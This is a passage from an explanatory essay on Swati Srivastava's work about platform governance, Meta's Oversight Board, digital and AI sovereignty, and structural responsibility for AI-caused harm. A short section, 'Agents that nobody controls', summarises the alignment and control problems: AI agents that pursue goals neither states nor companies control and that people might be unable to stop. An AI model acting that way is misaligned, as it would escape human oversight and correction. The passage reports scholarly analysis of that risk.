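
The Oversight Board's best-known early case concerned Trump, whom Facebook suspended after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board upheld the suspension that May but criticised the company for setting no time limit, saying that "Facebook cannot make up the rules as it goes". Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

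Srivastava returned to the Board in *Meta's Mandate-Free Governance* (2023), an essay for New America. By then the Board had issued 35 case decisions and two advisory opinions on policy, or little more than one decision a month from roughly six million eligible posts. She described it as an example of "private polity-making", in which a company governs publics around the world without a mandate from any state. The Board differs from ordinary self-regulation, which covers a company's own conduct, and from a war contractor, which carries out a task assigned by a government.

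She called this unprecedented. That claim is in tension with her own account of Amnesty, another private body that assembled a global public without a mandate, although Amnesty could not remove anyone's speech.

The Board helps Facebook with only one of the two tests in Srivastava's earlier article. Its lawyers and journalists bring knowledge of speech and human rights that Facebook lacked, although Srivastava points out that the Board had no computer scientists or software engineers. It doesn't help with consent, because users didn't vote for it. She still thought Facebook was better prepared than Twitter. In October 2022 Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, promised that a moderation council would meet before any major decision, then restored Trump's account within weeks based on a user poll.

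The Board has since gained influence over more of Meta's systems. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, it reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. Some dealt with automated enforcement, which users still could not challenge directly when Srivastava wrote in 2023. Others changed what people could say. After Meta agreed to allow an Iranian protest slogan against Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the number of Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29 per cent across the accounts the Board compared.

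That 75 per cent is the Board's own measure of success, and it counts a small fix the same as a change of policy. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations, as the AFP journalist Tom Barfield explains in *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Barfield that moderation on Meta's platforms had worsened since the Board began. He said effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with power to change how the platforms work.

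Money is now the more pressing concern. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year to the Oversight Board for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. The following month, according to Reuters, the Board secured another $13 million to keep it running through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back over a ruling it dislikes. But Meta alone decides whether to put in more, which is a serious weakness for a body with no electorate or legal mandate.

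The Board's work has nevertheless widened. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Louise Turner (2026) of Meta announced the Board's first review of how the company disables whole accounts. On 2 December 2026 the Board took up another account case, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. The account had posted nothing else. Its owner never appealed, and Meta referred the case because it finds such decisions difficult.

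The Oversight Board has also become blunter. In October 2026 its co-chairs criticised Meta over the removal of an account belonging to "No Kings", an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and over restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. They added that Meta had still not published measures of how well it protects elections. The Board had requested these measures after Brazil's 2022 election, but it cannot force Meta to publish them.

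### Platform rule and the people in charge

Srivastava's most recent article on the subject deals only with Facebook. In *Platform rule* (2026), which the *European Journal of International Relations* published online in April, she writes a political history of "platform rule", her term for the state-like rulemaking power a platform holds over its users across borders. She starts by noting that Facebook, with over three billion users, has direct access to more people than any state or nonstate actor in history. The people under this rule are "networked publics", which form and interact through the platform.

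The new term may help with the difficulty over authority, because one can speak of rule without assuming that the ruled have accepted it. Facebook's size supports the argument less, because direct access to three billion people does not amount to power over them, and Facebook cannot tax or imprison anyone. The comparison with a state therefore has to rest on the rules Facebook makes and on what users lose by breaking them.

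In *Platforms are People Too* (2025), Jonathan Fisher and Idayat Hassan accept that algorithms may underpin how social media content affects politics, but they focus on the executives and their representatives who, they argue, direct social media companies' policies and conduct their international relations. They say IR scholars have paid these people little critical attention.

Executives explain sudden policy changes better than the opacity of algorithms does, including in some of Srivastava's own examples. Musk set aside the council he had promised, and Zuckerberg's decision to end American fact-checking in January 2025 came as a surprise. Opacity explains neither event, nor why two companies with similar technology handled Trump's return so differently.

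They explain much less about the everyday sorting that Srivastava describes in her 2021 article. Amazon's recruitment algorithm marked down applicants from women's colleges without anyone at the company having to decide against them.

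## AI, digital sovereignty and responsibility for harm

Facebook makes rules mostly for its own users, but AI companies also supply governments, so a state may want to regulate a firm it needs in order to govern. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) examine how this affects digital sovereignty, a contested term for a state's control over digital technology or the capacity it gains through that technology. Justin Bullock, then at Texas A&M University, studies AI in public administration. Their essay is a draft from October 2024 that Srivastava still listed as work in progress in August 2026. It is meant to set an agenda for other researchers and relies on published examples rather than new data like the minutes Srivastava collected on the East India Company.

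### Three kinds of power

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as one actor getting another to do something it would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes, a political theorist, argued in 1974 that this definition misses two less visible kinds of power: controlling which issues come up for decision and shaping what people want. Doris Fuchs, who studies global companies, later adapted Lukes's scheme, and Srivastava and Bullock use her version.

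Instrumental power is direct, observable influence that comes from an actor's resources, as when a company donates to a politician's campaign. Structural power comes from an actor's position. For example, a company that dominates a market can set the agenda for everyone else in it. Discursive power is influence over ideas, including what people want and how they see themselves.

Apple could use all three to sell its Vision Pro headset. It could lobby against scrutiny of the device's effect on privacy, connect it smoothly to the iPhones people already own, and encourage customers to see it as a mark of status. Researchers can track the lobbying money, but a company's effect on people's preferences is much harder to measure.

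Srivastava and Bullock look for each kind of power in violence, markets and rights, the same three areas as in *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*. They do this for governments, companies and autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that carry out a task while people take no active role. Their examples for rights include the following.

| Who governs | Instrumental power | Structural power | Discursive power |
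|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Police and courts use AI to analyse evidence and recommend judgments | Courts use AI to assign cases and to benchmark judges' decisions | Officials present lost privacy as a fair price for public safety |
| Companies | Employers monitor their workers | Hiring software sorts applicants who cannot see how it works | Platforms make data collection seem inevitable |
| Autonomous AI agents | Systems decide asylum cases to clear a backlog | Automation weakens workers' bargaining power | People come to see machine decisions as less biased than human ones |

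Hiring shows why the essay separates structural from instrumental power. American law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, but researchers have found that some hiring algorithms systematically rank applicants lower for these reasons. Applicants who don't know how the software ranked them have little basis for a complaint. The employer therefore has an advantage over them even if nobody at the company meant to discriminate.

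The examples for AI agents are less convincing. Srivastava and Bullock include people whom facial recognition misidentifies, but a police force chose that software and acts on its results. They defend treating AI systems as agents by comparing them with bureaucracies and international organisations, which scholars already describe as having goals of their own. The comparison is a reasonable argument that something other than a person can be an agent, but it doesn't show that the software holds the power here, since the police could stop using it.

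### Sovereignty over AI and through AI

The essay's central claim depends on two meanings of sovereignty. Sovereignty as an institution is the shared understanding among states that only they hold supreme political authority, while sovereignty as a practice is the work of governing, which states often do with private help. These are close to what Srivastava's book calls Idealized and Lived Sovereignty. Srivastava and Bullock argue that states seek sovereignty *over* AI in the first sense while gaining sovereign capacity *through* AI in the second, and that private companies own much of this AI.

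The European Union's Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act and AI Act present Europe as an authority over technology companies, most of them foreign. But the EU has also worked with American companies to build a "sovereign cloud". Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power on a provider's machines, and a sovereign cloud adds assurances that the customer's own jurisdiction will control the data. Hiring American companies would defeat the purpose if sovereignty meant only keeping rivals out. Srivastava and Bullock think digital sovereignty covers a range of policies, some of which governments carry out with private interests.

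The market for such services has since grown. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies selling national governments "sovereign" clouds, language models and AI factories (data centres built for AI), and warns that the sellers may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, argued in 2026 that Europe's hopes for AI sovereignty are closely tied to its dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud services.

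This supports the claim that states rely on companies, but it is less clear that this reliance makes them more capable. A government that buys a service it cannot replace may work better at first but have less bargaining power later. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission's warning about "one-way dependence on other countries", but they do not explain how to tell useful cooperation from that kind of dependence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers a definition that may help, describing AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and treating dependence as something to manage. On that view, a reasonable test of a sovereign cloud is whether the government could still regulate the company that runs it.

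### A test from India

Srivastava and Bullock also expect that if AI becomes fully embedded in government, states will make more claims of supreme authority over AI, even as state power depends on it. Their argument can be applied to what India did in February 2026, after they wrote.

Swarnim Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* that, at a summit in New Delhi that month, India's government announced an increase in national computing capacity and put new emphasis on domestically developed models. According to *What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?*, an article in the newsletter Continental Currents, the government wants to decide who gets computing power and on what terms, but is not trying to replace American technology entirely.

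This fits the central claim well, because the government claims authority over a system that it partly depends on foreign companies to supply. But it is a weak test, since most governments both buy and regulate technology. A state that built its AI without private companies, or stopped claiming authority over AI, would be evidence against the claim. The prediction is harder to assess from one announcement, because Indian officials were already talking about "sovereign AI" in 2023.

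The essay's discussion of India is confusing. It quotes an Indian official who described two options in 2023. The first was to be content with any AI ecosystem in India, even one driven by Google or Meta. The official said this was not enough and preferred the second, sovereign AI with computing infrastructure and uses in health care, farming and translation. Srivastava and Bullock match the first option with sovereignty as an institution, where the state aims for self-sufficiency or control. But a state that is content to let Google drive its AI has given up on both aims. The second option seems to combine the two meanings of sovereignty, since it includes both a national claim to AI and practical uses in governing.

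The Indian case also involves the United States. According to *What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?*, the Trump administration uses "sovereign AI" to mean that countries run AI systems on their own terms while the chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure remain under American control. Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* recounts that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, promoted American AI to partner countries at the same summit. A country that relies on an American company may therefore also rely on Washington. An Indian opinion article, NDTV's *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, warns that a directive in one jurisdiction can switch off a capability another country needs. Srivastava and Bullock recognise this double dependence when they describe China's digital sovereignty as a response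 to both public and private American power.

### Could companies replace states?

Political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman gave a more dramatic account in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. They described an emerging "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power that once belonged only to states. In their view, the largest companies have in effect become sovereign in the digital realms they created.

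Much evidence supports this view. The most capable AI systems require huge amounts of data and computing power and a small pool of highly skilled people, which private companies have brought together. The French commission wrote that public power "appears largely outmatched" in AI. Weymouth (2025) argues in *Digital Disintegration* that the liberal international order was designed to discipline states and is badly equipped to manage the power of companies that own digital infrastructure. A government that needs a leading model but cannot build one may have little sovereign authority in practice.

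Srivastava and Bullock reject the technopolar conclusion partly because states still control who counts as a state. The largest technology companies are richer than most countries, but they cannot join the United Nations or sign peace treaties. The political scientist J. Samuel Barkin calls this a "sovereignty cartel". States can also treat a powerful company as a reason to claim more control. China forced out Jack Ma, the former head of Alibaba, and restricted the data that companies may use to train generative AI. The United States limited China's access to advanced chips. Srivastava and Bullock credit the CHIPS Act of 2022 for this, but the main limits came from separate export rules. They also argue that companies can make a state stronger, so a gain for one need not be a loss for the other.

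The point about the United Nations is the weakest of these, because Bremmer and Suleyman were writing about power, and a company can have great power without a seat there. The East India Company ruled Bengal even though other Europeans might have refused to recognise it as a sovereign. China's treatment of Alibaba is better evidence, since it shows a government imposing its will on a very large company. But China and the United States have enormous markets and strong technology industries, and the technopolar view remains more plausible for a small country that has neither.

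Even a state that can control AI companies may not use that power to protect people. Srivastava and Bullock note that many states have endorsed international guidelines on ethical AI, but do not settle under what conditions states will regulate in ways that protect rights. Srivastava returned to regulation in a May 2025 essay for New America, "Regulate or Innovate? Governing AI Amid the Race for AI Sovereignty".

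### Agents that nobody controls

In 2024, Srivastava and Bullock wrote that autonomous agents could not do most of the tasks that matter in markets, but could do some of them faster and on a larger scale than any person. Their example was high-frequency trading, in which algorithms place the bids. Many people believe this kind of trading played a large part in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by 1,000 points.

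Agents have improved a great deal since then. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The essay therefore understates what agents can do now.

The essay's short passage on AI safety describes the alignment problem, in which an agent's goals differ from those of the people who design or deploy it, and the control problem, in which agents outcompete people at general tasks and people can no longer meaningfully control them. Srivastava and Bullock write that AI agents may therefore pursue goals that neither governments nor companies control. "Sovereign AI" would then mean something entirely different from a national computing programme, and cooperation between states, companies and AI agents could become extremely difficult. Srivastava and Bullock do not estimate how likely this is or recommend a way to prevent it.

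The comparison with bureaucracies is less helpful here because the control problem is about agents that people might be unable to stop. A bureaucracy can drift from the goals of the people who set it up too, but a government can usually reorganise or close it. States could refuse to recognise such an agent's authority, as they do with companies, but that would not give them back control of the agent.

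### Harm without a single culprit

It can be hard to say who should answer for what an AI system does, even while people still control it. Srivastava and Bullock warn that autonomous weapons may make people feel less responsible for violence and help them deny their part in it. More ordinary systems have a similar problem. If a hiring program treats women unfairly, the causes may include old employment records, a software vendor, an employer who wanted to save time and a regulator who never checked the program.

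The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed an influential account of such cases in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer has bought the building. Rents near her work are too high, so she looks further away and spends her savings on a car to commute. She finds an apartment, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Sandy may become homeless even though the developer, the landlord and everyone else have followed the law and ordinary business practice. Young calls this structural injustice, meaning unjust harm that many people produce through ordinary actions, with no single person at fault.

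Young thought the usual way of assigning responsibility, finding the person at fault and holding them liable, could not deal with this kind of harm. She proposed that everyone who takes part in the processes behind an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. How much each should do depends on things like their power and how much they benefit. This responsibility is mostly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. They still need to study the past, because they cannot change a housing market without knowing how it produces homelessness. But Young did not want them to study the past to find a perpetrator, and she worried that blame would make people defensive.

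Critics have complained that structural accounts are vague and let people avoid targeted accountability. Srivastava and Lauren Muscott (2021) answer them in *How to Hold Unjust Structures Responsible in International Relations*, mainly by distinguishing a framework, a theory and an action. A framework is a general view of what injustice is like. Theories within it can explain particular harms and identify who is responsible for them, and actions are what people do in response. Srivastava and Muscott argue that structural responsibility is a framework, so it is a mistake to expect it to identify the culprit in each case. They compare it to constructivism, which scholars first treated as a theory competing with realism and liberalism and later as a framework that can contain many theories.

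In the hiring example, applying the framework would mean examining how employment records, software and labour law work together. Under one theory, the vendor might be most responsible because it can change the product for every employer at once, while another might emphasise the employers who profit from cheap screening. The action could be an ordinary discrimination lawsuit, since Srivastava and Muscott say that structural responsibility does not require new kinds of action.

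This is also their answer to the objection that blaming structures excuses identifiable companies. They argue that a structural framework still allows targeted blame and liability, because a company can be part of an unjust system and still be at fault for something it did. They therefore find more use for blame in structural cases than Young did.

The answer works against the charge that structural thinking rules out blame, but companies could still use structural language to dilute blame. A vendor might agree, for example, that biased hiring is a problem for society as a whole. Srivastava and Muscott deliberately do not settle on one account of what structural responsibility means, where it lies or how people should meet it. This allows many theories, including some that would require very little of the vendor. The framework alone cannot establish which theory is better, so someone still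 has to argue for one.

Marin's later *Structural Responsibility* criticises the view, common among theorists, that structures mainly constrain people and that change therefore has to come from outside. She argues that actions can transform structures because structures give actions their social meaning. If she is right, an engineer or purchasing manager may be able to change an unjust practice inside their company, and it would be harder for them to claim that the system left them no choice.

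Srivastava was interested in responsibility before she worked on AI, and wrote an encyclopedia article on corporate responsibility in 2020. By the time she was at New America, her latest work included theorising how to attribute responsibility in complex AI systems for systemic harms, according to a Social Science Research Council profile.

Srivastava brings the two subjects together in *Responsible AI and Structural Justice*, her second book. As of August 2026, her CV listed it as forthcoming in Cambridge University Press's series Elements in AI Ethics and Society. The title suggests that she will apply the structural approach to AI. The subtitle describes blame as hard to find rather than absent, which is consistent with her earlier view that particular companies can still bear some of it.
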